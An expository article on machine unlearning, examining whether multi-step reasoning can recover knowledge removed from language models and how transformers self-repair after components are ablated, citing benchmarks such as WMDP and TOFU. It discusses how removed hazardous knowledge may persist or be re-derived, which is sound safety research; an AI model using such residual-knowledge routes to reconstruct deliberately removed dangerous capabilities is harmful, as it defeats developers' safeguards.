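# Can Multi-Step Inference Recover Knowledge Removed from an AI Model?

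## What does it mean to remove knowledge from a model?

Machine unlearning is the attempt to make a trained AI model lose something it has learned, without retraining it from the start. The term goes back to a 2015 paper by Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang. Much of the early work responded to European data protection law, which gives people a right to have their data erased. Deleting a record from a database does not change a model that has already trained on it. Developers now want to remove other things as well. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) mentions copyrighted novels, artistic styles, toxic language, and knowledge that could help someone build a chemical or biological weapon.

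A model's knowledge is stored in its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Facts don't have separate entries that can be looked up and deleted, so researchers have to remove them indirectly. They also have to check the removal indirectly, usually by asking the model a question and looking at the answer. How much they can learn from that answer depends on how the model produces it.

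### One pass and many passes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a single pass, the network turns each token of the prompt into a vector (a list of numbers) and sends the vectors through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer updates the vectors by adding to them, partly using information from other tokens. Researchers call the vectors between layers activations or hidden states. At the end, the network produces a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

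One pass therefore yields one token. To write a sentence, the software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. It can take the most probable token every time (greedy decoding) or draw one at random according to the probabilities (sampling).

Diffusion models, which many image generators use, start from random noise. In a single pass, the network receives a noisy image, the user's text prompt and the current noise level, and estimates the noise. The software makes one denoising update by subtracting part of that estimate from the image, then feeds the slightly cleaner image back in. A few dozen rounds usually produce a finished picture. Some language models now work similarly, starting with a row of blanks and filling them in over several rounds. *Machine Unlearning for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies unlearning to two of these, LLaDA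 and Dream.

Iterative inference is computation in which later steps work on the results of earlier ones. This happens on a small scale within a single pass, since each layer works on what the previous layers produced, and on a much larger scale in reasoning models, which write at length before they answer. *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes the output of such a model as a reasoning trace of steps $r_1, r_2, \dots, r_T$ followed by a final answer $y$. Each step becomes input to every later pass. When an agent runs a search, the results it reads also become input to later passes. Test-time compute is the total computation a model spends on a query in this way.

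The weights stay fixed throughout, and only the input to each pass changes. But a network that cannot complete "She was born in" when given only the question may be able to do so when the input also includes two pages of notes it has already generated.

### Three kinds of removal

Data filtering comes first, before training. Developers search the training data for unwanted material and leave it out, so the weights never adjust to it. They have to know in advance what to look for, and if they change their minds after training, they need a new training run.

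In unlearning, developers take a finished model and train it a little further, with an objective designed to remove chosen knowledge. This produces a new set of weights. Unlearning is usually called concept erasure when it is used to stop an image generator from producing some object, style or person.

Ablation means switching off or overwriting part of a network. A researcher might replace a component's output with zeros or its average value, or delete a single direction from the activations. If $d$ is a vector of length one pointing in that direction and $h$ is the activation, the network's later steps use $h - (h \cdot d)\,d$, which has nothing left along $d$. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) uses a related method with a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that splits activations into many separate features, ideally one per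 recognisable topic. The method, clamping, holds chosen features at a fixed value. Ablation may act only while the network runs, leaving the weights unchanged, or engineers may write the change into the weights.

Filters that screen a model's answers belong to none of the three. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) points out that such guardrails leave the weights unchanged, so they remove nothing the model learned.

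### Forgetting as an optimisation problem

Most unlearning methods need two collections of data. The forget set $D_f$ stands for what should go, and the retain set $D_r$ for what should stay. Wang and colleagues give the usual objective, in which $\theta$ stands for the weights:

$$\min_\theta \; \ell_f(\theta; D_f) + \gamma\, \ell_r(\theta; D_r)$$

The forget loss $\ell_f$ falls as the model gets worse on the forget set, while the retain loss $\ell_r$, weighted by $\gamma$, rises if the model gets worse on everything else. Without a retain term, the problem would be trivial, since a model that outputs gibberish has forgotten everything. Methods differ mainly in their choice of $\ell_f$.

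**Gradient ascent (GA)** runs ordinary training backwards. Training raises the probability $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ that the model gives to the correct text $y$ after a prompt $x$. GA lowers it, by minimising

$$\ell_f^{\mathrm{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\big[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over the forget set. The trouble is that this loss has no floor. As a probability approaches zero its logarithm heads for minus infinity, so there is always something more to gain by pushing further. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, work through a simple classifier in which an example that the model has already forgotten goes on pulling at the weights about as hard as ever. The model may pass close to the desired state, but nothing in the loss makes it stop there.

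**Negative preference optimization (NPO)** is Zhang and colleagues' repair. They began with direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers, one better and one worse, and they dropped the better answer. With $p_0$ for the original model's probabilities, the loss becomes

$$\ell_f^{\mathrm{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_0(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

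Unlike the GA loss, the NPO loss has a floor at zero. Its gradient is the GA gradient times a weight that starts at 1 and shrinks as the model forgets the example, at a rate set by $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the weight is still about 0.4 when an answer's probability has dropped to a millionth of its original value. It falls to about 0.02 when the probability reaches $10^{-20}$ of its original value, which is possible for a long answer because token probabilities multiply. As $\beta$ goes to zero, NPO reduces to GA.

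Both losses look only at the probability of particular answers to particular prompts. Neither has a term for other routes to the same fact.

**Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU)** goes after activations instead of outputs. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, pick one layer and train the model so that, on hazardous text, the activations there move towards a meaningless target:

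$$\ell_f^{\mathrm{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_f}\left[\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t \in x} \big\lVert M_\theta(t) - c\,u \big\rVert^2\right]$$

Here $M_\theta(t)$ is the activation at token $t$, $L$ is the number of tokens in the text, $u$ is a random direction that stays the same throughout training, and $c$ is a number that makes the target long. The retain loss penalises any drift from the original model's activations on harmless text, which Li and colleagues took from Wikipedia. They update only the chosen layer and the two before it. Later layers keep their old weights, so the method relies on garbling the activations that reach them.

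### The retrained reference

When has a model forgotten? The classic answer is a comparison with a model that never saw the material. Take the original training data, leave out the forget set, train again from scratch, and the outcome is the retrained reference. Training involves chance (the starting weights, the order of the data), so two runs never give quite the same model, and the definitions compare probability distributions over models. Exact unlearning means that the unlearning procedure gives the same distribution as retraining. Approximate unlearning asks for closeness. In one common version, for every set $R$ of possible models,

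$$\Pr[\text{unlearned} \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\text{retrained} \in R] + \delta$$

and the same has to hold with the two swapped. If $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero, the unlearning is exact. For large language models this mostly remains an ideal. Retraining costs too much, and *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) calls formal guarantees of this sort impractical for them. GA, NPO and RMU are all approximate methods, and none comes with such a guarantee.

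Triantafillou and colleagues stress that a model retrained without the forget set may still get some of it right, because it can generalise from the remaining data. For example, if two photographs of cats are deleted from a collection of thousands, a retrained classifier still recognises cats. This is a success by the classic definition, but a failure for someone who wanted to remove the concept of a cat. That person would need a different reference, a model trained on no cats at all. Triantafillou and colleagues propose calling the goal of matching the retrained model "untraining" and keeping "unlearning" for the goal of removing the concept. Yoon and colleagues would rather keep "unlearning" for the first goal and find other names for the rest. Most of the literature uses the same word for both.

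The same difficulty is greater for facts. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model made to forget that "Paris is the capital of France" should also avoid stating that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. A forget set does not determine the answer, and a model that keeps enough related facts may be able to infer the missing one.

Some researchers don't use a retrained model as the reference. In *Large Language Model Unlearning*, Yao, Xu and Liu (2023) wanted the outputs on harmful prompts to move as far as possible from the original ones, and would have accepted nonsense strings. They stated that this goal differed from matching a retrained model. Meeting it may be good enough for stopping harmful output, but it is weak evidence about what the weights still hold.

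### Four test sets

Four collections of questions come up again and again in research on language models.

In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. They gave a model a short extra round of training on these profiles, then set the task of removing what it had learned about 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because the authors are fictional, no model can have learned these facts elsewhere. Retraining without the removed authors takes little compute, because only the extra round has to be repeated.

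WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) tests knowledge that a model acquired in its main training. The published version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Experts wrote the questions to be closely related to dangerous knowledge without revealing it, so the benchmark measures that knowledge only indirectly. WMDP is still in regular use. For example, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) uses it to compare its method with NPO and RMU.

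*RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for removing a model's knowledge of 200 famous people, including Stephen King. It supplies only the name of the person to forget, with no forget set or retain set for training, because the researchers reason that nobody could find every passage that taught a model about Stephen King. The benchmark has 13,131 probes for knowledge of these people, more than half of them adversarial prompts (such as role play or reversed questions), and 11,379 probes for neighbouring facts that the model should keep.

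*MUSE* (Shi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tests the removal of either the Harry Potter novels or a set of BBC news articles. It checks six properties, including whether the model can continue a passage word for word, whether it can answer questions about the content, and whether an outsider could tell that the text was in the training data. For the novels, the retain set consists of fan-wiki articles about the same books, so even a perfectly retrained model would know a fair amount about their content.

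| Test set | What the scorer looks at | Comparison with a retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Greedy answers; probabilities of true and false answers | Yes |
| WMDP | The highest of four logits, for A, B, C and D | No |
| RWKU | Filled-in blanks, answers to questions and to adversarial prompts | No |
| MUSE | Continued passages, short answers, the model's loss on the text | Mainly for traces of the training data |

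The WMDP procedure is the simplest. The software runs the network once on each question and picks whichever of the four answer choices gets the largest number, so the model writes no reasoning. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score on the benchmark likely lacks the knowledge it would need to help an attacker. That is a lot to infer from a single pass, because the model might be able to do more with more time.

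An unlearned model may name the wrong city when asked where one of TOFU's fictional authors was born. Given two thousand tokens to think, it might work out the right city from what it still knows about her parents and books. It might also name the right city once in fifty samples, or find it in a file it has permission to open. A test that scores only the first short answer can't distinguish these cases from each other or from a model that has really lost the fact.

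## Can extra computation bring back information that is gone?

If an unlearned model gets an author's birthplace right only after long reasoning, without outside information, then either it guessed correctly or its weights already contained information that led to the answer. Information theory makes this argument precise.

### A limit on what inference can recover

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. A fact $F$ that is equally likely to take any of $n$ values has entropy $H(F) = \log_2 n$, so a coin toss has one bit. Write $H(F \mid W)$ for the uncertainty that remains, on average, for someone who has seen $W$. The mutual information between the two is the drop in uncertainty:

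$$I(F; W) = H(F) - H(F \mid W)$$

It is zero if $W$ has no bearing on $F$, and it equals $H(F)$ if $W$ settles the matter.

An author's birthplace isn't random, so calculating mutual information requires a thought experiment in which we draw the city at random, write the training data to match, train the model and then unlearn the fact. Mutual information describes that whole procedure. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) likewise point out that the information weights carry about training data is a property of the sampling and training, not of any single set of weights.

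Now let $W$ be the weights after unlearning, $X$ everything that reaches the model from outside while it runs (the prompt, files, search results), and $Y$ everything it writes. The data-processing inequality, a standard theorem, rules out gaining information about $F$ merely by processing $W$ and $X$:

$$I(F; Y) \le I(F; W, X)$$

The number of steps doesn't appear anywhere in this. $Y$ can be one token or a reasoning trace of ten thousand, because every step works on $W$, $X$ and earlier results that themselves came from $W$ and $X$. (With a search tool, $X$ has to include everything the tool could return, since the model chooses its queries as it goes.)

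Random sampling doesn't raise the limit either. The random numbers have no connection with the city, so they add no information about it beyond what $W$ and $X$ already provide. A model with no information about the city that picks among 16 cities at random will still name the right one at least once in fifty attempts about 96% of the time. It will also name nearly all of the others, and nothing in the fifty answers marks the correct one, so a scorer who gives credit for any correct sample is using the answer key to pick it out.

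The inequality assumes fixed weights, whereas further training changes the weights using new data. Rosati and colleagues construct a model that has no information about its target and learns the target in one training step. They note that such results do not change the limits on inference.

### Where a recovered fact can come from

Let $K$ stand for the facts that the model was meant to keep, and assume that it did keep them. The limit then splits into three parts:

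$$I(F; W, X) = I(F; K) + I(F; W \mid K) + I(F; X \mid W)$$

The first term is what the kept facts reveal about the removed one, and a model that uses it is re-deriving the fact. The second is residual knowledge, which is whatever the weights reveal about $F$ beyond what the kept facts imply. The third is the information the inputs add, which makes outside recovery possible. If all three are zero, the model can only guess, so a tester has to subtract the guessing rate before drawing conclusions from correct answers.

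Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, looked for residual knowledge directly. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to tell whether a text belonged to the forget set. On TOFU and MUSE, the probes could still do so after unlearning, even where TOFU's usual score suggested that unlearning had succeeded. This is good evidence that traces survive, but membership in the forget set is at most one bit of information per text, and detecting it does not recover facts such as a person's birthplace.

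### Sixteen cities

Suppose an author is equally likely to have been born in any of 16 cities, so the uncertainty about her birthplace is $\log_2 16 = 4$ bits. Developers remove her birthplace from the model, but it keeps three other facts about her: she grew up by the sea, her first language was Portuguese, and her father worked on the city's trams. If each fact halves the number of remaining cities, two cities and one bit of uncertainty are left, so the three facts have supplied three bits.

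If the model is asked for her birthplace in one pass, it might not combine the three clues at all, and would then be right about 6% of the time. With room to reason, it can write down the clues, check the cities against them and narrow the list to two. It then has to guess between those two, and more reasoning can't raise its accuracy above 50% on average without residual knowledge or outside help.

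| What the model has to go on | Bits about the city | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 6.25% |
| Kept facts that leave two cities | 3 | 50% |
| The same, plus a residual trace that favours the right one nine times in ten | About 3.5 | 90% |
| The same kept facts, plus a document that names the city | 4 | 100% |

So a jump from 6% to 50% accuracy when reasoning is switched on isn't evidence that unlearning left anything behind. Accuracy above 50% would be evidence, provided the model received no outside information. One correct answer about one author proves very little, but 70 correct answers about a hundred authors set up this way would be four standard deviations above the limit. Even half a bit of leftover information raises the best possible accuracy from 50% to 90%.

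### Why more steps can still help

The inequality gives the most that a model could recover with unlimited computation, but a single pass may recover much less. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) illustrate this in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* with encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages contain the opponent's plans in the ordinary mathematical sense, because someone with infinite computing power could decrypt them, but anyone else learns next to nothing from them.

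Xu and colleagues therefore measure information relative to a family $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors that the observer is able to run. They define $H_\mathcal{V}(F \mid W)$ as the lowest average value of $-\log p$ that any predictor in the family can reach, where $p$ is the probability it gives to the true answer after seeing $W$. $H_\mathcal{V}(F)$ is the same thing without $W$. The usable information is

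$$I_\mathcal{V}(W \to F) = H_\mathcal{V}(F) - H_\mathcal{V}(F \mid W)$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains only the predictors that one pass can compute, usable information may be close to zero even for a fact that the weights hold in full. Decrypting a message raises its usable information, so the data-processing inequality does not hold for usable information. More steps give a model a larger family of predictors, which in the 16-city case can raise usable information towards the ordinary mutual information, but not above it.

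*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that activations can hold a lot of information in a tangled, nonlinear form that linear predictors can hardly use. Failing to find a fact with a linear probe is therefore poor evidence that the fact is gone.

Computation can, in one sense, create new information. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) discusses pseudorandom generators, programs that stretch a short seed into a long string that an observer with limited time can't predict. The string is new information to that observer, but none of it is about the outside world, so a model can't recover a person's birthplace this way.

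In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested three ordinary models whose reasoning can be switched on and off, mostly with simple factual questions that need no chain of deductions. Reasoning still helped, and in some cases nearly doubled the share of questions that a model got right in at least one of many samples. They then replaced the reasoning of one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. This filler contains nothing about the answer, but compared with no reasoning, it raised first-attempt accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. A single "Let me think." did worse than the repeated version, so some of the gain came from the extra computation. On the first set, performance improved up to about 2,000 tokens of filler and then declined, and filler never matched real reasoning.

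The content of the reasoning explains most of the remaining gain. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the related facts that the model had recalled while reasoning, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and gave the list back to the model with reasoning turned off. This recovered most of the gain from full reasoning. Since the facts had come from the model itself, the list made stored information easier to reach without adding any from outside.

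In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to separate stored facts from missing ones. They tested models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if a model, with reasoning off, could usually supply it when given the passage leading up to it. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four differently worded questions about it, two of them in reverse. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not directly recall a quarter to a third of them. In models built for reasoning, turning reasoning on recovered 40–65% of the facts that were encoded but not known, compared with 5–20% of those that were not encoded. The 5–20% may include deductions and educated guesses, as well as stored facts that the encoding test missed.

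These models had not undergone unlearning, so the percentages don't carry over to models that have. But they do show how much knowledge a normally working model can store without being able to retrieve it, and an unlearning method could increase that amount.

### Which facts a model can work out

GPT-4 invented the fictional authors in TOFU, so general knowledge about geography or literature cannot establish where one of them was born. It can narrow the options, though. Maini and colleagues gave GPT-4 a birthplace, gender and birth year for each author and told it to generate a name to match. They also asked it to put the full name in every question, so the prompt includes a name that is a clue to the birthplace.

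*TULIP* (2026) includes an example that goes in the other direction, from birthplace to name. The question was which author was born in Tokyo on 30 May 1952. The correct answer was Takashi Nakamura, but the retrained reference answered Hiroshi Saito, another plausible Japanese name.

Other TOFU questions make the answer much easier to guess. One is about the inspiration Elvin Mammadov drew from "his home city, Baku". The removed answer mentions rich culture, history and bustling life, and the retrained reference gave rich history, diverse culture and a lively atmosphere. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) treats this as a leak, and reports a high leakage rate for the retrained reference on direct questions. But much the same description would fit most large cities, so the answer is a good guess from the prompt and belongs in the baseline.

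A specific birthplace is different. TOFU's forget set covers everything about an author, so facts about the author's parents and books should also be removed. If a model infers the city from those facts, it is indirectly using residual knowledge.

WMDP is harder to interpret, because some of its answers follow from general knowledge or from the wording. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) quotes a question about what the `-max_len` flag does in LibFuzzer, a software testing tool. Someone who had never heard of LibFuzzer could probably work out that it sets the maximum length of a test input. The length of the options can also help. In the biology questions, the longest of the four options is correct 42% of the time, according to *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024). The same paper looked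 at 172 questions that Gemma 2B, a small model, answered correctly in all 24 orderings of the options. The model still answered 39 of them correctly in every ordering when given only the options.

The guessing baseline for such items is well above 25%, and a model that reasons at length has more chance to exploit these clues. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, made a more robust subset of the biology questions and a fill-in-the-blank version to reduce the effect of shortcuts. These versions address test-taking tricks, but a model can still deduce some answers from ordinary biology.

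### Does re-derivation count as a failure?

If the standard is the retrained reference, re-derivation is not a failure when the reference can do it too. This standard is still in use: *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) treats TOFU's retrained models as an approximation of the ideal outcome. Brimhall, Mathew and colleagues (2025), in *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?*, turn it into a game in which an adversary has to tell an unlearned model from a retrained one. Unlearning succeeds if no efficient adversary can do noticeably better than chance. (All four methods they tried on an image classifier failed.)

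In the 16-city example, a retrained reference model with the same kept facts would also reach 50% by reasoning, so an unlearned model that scores 50% has passed. The comparison is fair only if both models use the same amount of computation. If the reference answered in one pass and scored 6%, the unlearned model would seem to have retained the removed information.

Whether this standard is right depends on the purpose of the removal. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes removing the influence of particular training data from suppressing certain outputs. If someone objects that a company used their records without consent, deleting the records and retraining the model may resolve the complaint, even if the new model can still infer things about them from data that other people agreed to share. The paper gives the example of a model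 that has never seen a person's records but infers their health status from similar people's records and a few details in the prompt. Such inferences may still matter under privacy law, since California's regulators count them as personal information when a business uses them to build a profile.

Preventing a capability is a stricter aim. Someone who wants to make a weapon doesn't care whether the model remembered a missing step or worked it out, and an answer that is right half the time is useful to anyone who can try both options. Matching the retrained reference doesn't show that the capability is gone, because the reference may have it too. The same inequality can show that a filtered model's weights contain no information about the excluded documents, but the permitted documents may teach the same thing. Bogen and colleagues point out that formulas for toxic molecules can be derived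 from a high-school chemistry curriculum, and that removing the whole subject to prevent this would probably go too far.

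## Do networks make up for parts that have been ablated?

Even a single pass involves some iterative inference, from layer to layer. When a researcher ablates one component, the later layers still run, and some give different outputs because their input has changed. These changes often offset part of the damage, an effect researchers call self-repair.

### A running guess

Most language models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer contains attention heads, which carry information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a block of simple units called neurons that processes each token's vector separately. The attention heads and MLPs add their outputs to each token's vector, and the running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the network normalises this total by dividing it by a factor proportional to its length, then multiplies it by the unembedding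 matrix to get the logits.

A researcher can also apply those last two steps early, for example after layer 10, to see what the network would predict if the remaining layers added nothing. This technique is called the logit lens. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, early predictions tend to be spread over many tokens, and later layers narrow them down. There are exceptions, including some pattern-completion tasks where the network settles on a token only in the last few layers.

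This gradual narrowing fits the iterative inference hypothesis, which holds that the residual stream carries a running guess at the answer and each layer reduces the error in it. *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* (Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber, 2016) proposed an early version for networks that also add up layer outputs, arguing that successive layers refine their estimates of the same features instead of computing new ones. *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference* (2017) tested the idea directly by running the last block of a trained 110-layer network 20 more times than in training. The activations exploded at first, but after the researchers scaled down the block's output, the extra steps corrected some borderline cases and raised accuracy.

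The main alternative to the running guess is the circuit hypothesis, which *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) describes as the view that components do specialised jobs along distinct pathways. Each hypothesis could be right about different parts of a network. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) supports the running guess, reporting that shallow layers rank likely answers at the top and deeper layers choose between them. However, *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) cites research concluding that deeper models do not use their extra layers for more complex computation. The logit lens shows which answer researchers can read off at a given layer, but not whether later layers depend on that answer, so it can't settle the question.

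*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) explains why the hypothesis predicts self-repair. Suppose that an early layer adds a signal to the residual stream indicating that a task needs to be done, such as copying a name, and that several heads can do it. The earliest of these heads does the task, and its output also signals to later heads that the task is done. If a researcher ablates that head, the original signal is still in the stream, so a later head does the task instead.

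### Direct and total effect

A token's logit is very nearly a sum of contributions from all the components. If $c_i$ is what component $i$ adds to the residual stream, $w$ is the token's row in the unembedding matrix and $S$ is the normalisation factor, then the component's direct effect on that token is

$$\mathrm{DE}_i = \frac{w \cdot c_i}{S}$$

This is how far the logit would fall if a researcher removed the component and froze everything else. The total effect is how far the logit actually falls when the later components are free to respond. Rushing and Nanda measure the gap between the two:

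$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\mathrm{DE}$$

Say a head contributes 3 logits to the correct token. Ablating it removes that contribution, so $\Delta\mathrm{DE} = -3$. If the token's logit falls by only 1, self-repair is $-1 - (-3) = 2$, and the rest of the network has made up two thirds of the head's direct effect. Losing 3 logits divides a token's odds relative to any other token by about 20, while losing 1 divides them by about 2.7.

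### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured both effects in a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla model. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played professionally (baseball). They ablated one layer at a time by replacing its output with its output on a different prompt, and repeated this with 15 such prompts because the results were noisy. Then they compared every later layer's direct effect before and after the ablation.

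In the examples in "The Hydra Effect", ablating one attention layer made a later attention layer contribute more. The name refers to the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. The paper also found that late MLPs normally lower the logit of the leading token, and that they lowered it less once the attention layer promoting that token was ablated. At the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logits. In later layers, less of the repair came from attention, and by layer 23 of 32 almost all of it came from MLPs lowering the logit less.

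This model showed self-repair even though it was trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Researchers had earlier guessed that dropout caused self-repair. McGrath and colleagues suggested, as a conjecture, that training may sometimes break components by accident, which would favor networks that can cope with the loss.

### Rescaling and reduced suppression

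Rushing and Nanda ablated individual attention heads in models from several families, using up to a million tokens of ordinary training text, and found self-repair in many later layers. The repair was rarely complete and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes the correct token's logit went up when they ablated a head that had been supporting it.

Some of the repair came from the normalisation step (called LayerNorm in many models), which had no part in the original explanations. A head that supports the correct token usually points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the residual stream, so removing it makes the stream shorter. The network then divides by a smaller number, and every remaining contribution grows. If $S$ is the factor before ablation and $S'$ the factor after, the change in the logit is

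$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}$$

If a token has a logit of 15, a head's direct effect on it is 0.5, and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02, the first term is $+0.30$ and the second is $-0.51$, so ablating the head lowers the logit by 0.21 instead of 0.5. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the loss, even though no other component's output has changed. Rushing and Nanda estimated that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but advised treating that figure as a rough indication.

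The other mechanism is called anti-erasure. For example, a head might add 1 logit to a token, and a later neuron might respond to the head by subtracting 0.7, for a net gain of 0.3. Ablating the head removes its 1 logit, but the neuron then no longer subtracts 0.7. The output therefore falls by 0.3 instead of 1, and the measured self-repair is 0.7. In Llama-7B, the neuron that contributed most to repair restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. Different prompts involved different neurons. In a small model, Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten biggest contributors on more than 16% of the tokens.

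Neither mechanism needs a spare head, so both are weaker evidence for iterative inference than the original examples of self-repair. Rushing and Nanda did find some direct support, in that certain heads contributed less when fed their own output a second time, as if the output included a signal that the task was done. But two common types of head, which find earlier tokens and continue repeated patterns, did not seem to undergo repair. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

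### Finding backups by removing the main route first

The best-studied case of backup heads involves GPT-2 small and sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". The model copies the right name to the output mainly through three heads, called name movers. Earlier research had identified eight backup heads that do more of this copying when the name movers are ablated.

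Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this compensation in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Before ablation, the logit of the right name exceeded that of the wrong one by 2.57. Ablating all three name movers reduced this margin only to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

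This is a problem for anyone who decides what to ablate by testing components one at a time. Gong and colleagues give a simple proof. Let $q$ be 1 when the main route is intact and 0 when it is gone, let $b$ be 1 when the backup is intact and 0 when it is gone, and suppose the answer's logit depends on

$$q + (1 - q)\,b$$

With the main route intact, the expression equals 1 for any value of $b$, so ablating the backup doesn't change the result. This test therefore can't distinguish the backup from a component with no role in the task. Once the main route is gone, the expression equals $b$, and the answer depends entirely on the backup.

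Their method, conditional co-ablation, therefore ablates each head twice, once in the intact model and once in a model that has already lost the main set, and records how much the output changes each time. It then ranks the heads by how much their effect grew. This ranking placed a documented backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best of the standard methods that examine only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage gave only 40%, so the result depended on which heads were missing, not just on how badly the model was damaged. Normalisation did not explain the result either, since holding the normalisation factors fixed raised the figure to 98%.

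They also checked that the selected heads did the repairing. After removing the name movers, they froze the top eight heads at their outputs from the intact model. The margin fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 when they froze eight random heads, though the random-head figure varied widely between runs.

The evidence is weaker beyond this one circuit. Only four of the top eight heads were on the documented list. In tests on other mechanisms, the ranking agreed with measured repair in 11 of 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. Ranking heads by how closely their activity follows that of the name movers, which requires no ablation, did almost as well on the main test, at 93%, so the backups are evidently less well hidden in a real model than in the proof.

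### Was the response there all along?

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that later components were already responding to the ablated one, in a fixed proportion, and that ablation only makes this response visible. Descriptions of self-repair usually imply instead that something switches on after the damage.

They tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, asking each whether statements were true or false. Every statement had a partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, carried slightly more than half of the model's total preference for the right verdict. Instead of deleting the core's signal, they turned it down in steps. On their scale, $\lambda = 1$ is the normal signal, $\lambda = 0$ is halfway between the values for the true and false statements, and $\lambda = -1$ is the value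 from the opposite statement. At each step they measured the contribution $E_r$ of a later component $r$ to the correct verdict. Over this range it roughly followed a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

A component with a negative slope $\gamma_r$ is a counterweight, because it contributes less when the core's signal is strong and more when the signal is weak. One neuron in Qwen2.5-7B has an $\mathrm{own}_r$ of about $-1.78$ for true statements and a slope of $-1.16$. In normal operation, the line gives a contribution of $-2.94$, so the neuron works against the right answer. When the core's signal is neutralised, the contribution rises to $-1.78$. An experimenter who compared only these two contributions would record 1.16 logits of self-repair, even though the neuron followed the same rule throughout.

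Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Components whose input weights lined up more closely with the core's output also tended to have steeper slopes, with a rank correlation of 0.73. This suggests that the coupling is part of the trained network rather than a product of the ablation.

The crucial evidence comes from intermediate doses, where the measured responses changed smoothly. This counts against a backup that switches on at some level of damage, which would produce a flat line and then a jump, but it doesn't establish that the response is linear. Ahmad and colleagues report that a curve fitted to the same points predicted the held-out doses considerably better than a straight line, although the curve bent only slightly. They also chose components whose outputs were associated with words for truth or falsehood,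 so the sample wasn't random.

Two of the older findings, anti-erasure and the late MLPs in Chinchilla, fit this account almost perfectly. An eraser that weakens when its target is removed is a counterweight, and McGrath and colleagues had already described the effects they saw as approximately linear. The account may also explain some of the noise in earlier experiments, because setting a component to zero, or to its average, corresponds to a different value of $\lambda$ for each prompt. When Ahmad and colleagues calculated these values for one name mover in GPT-2 small, averaging put 40% of the prompt pairs outside the range from $-1$ to $1$, and the straight line no longer holds outside that range.

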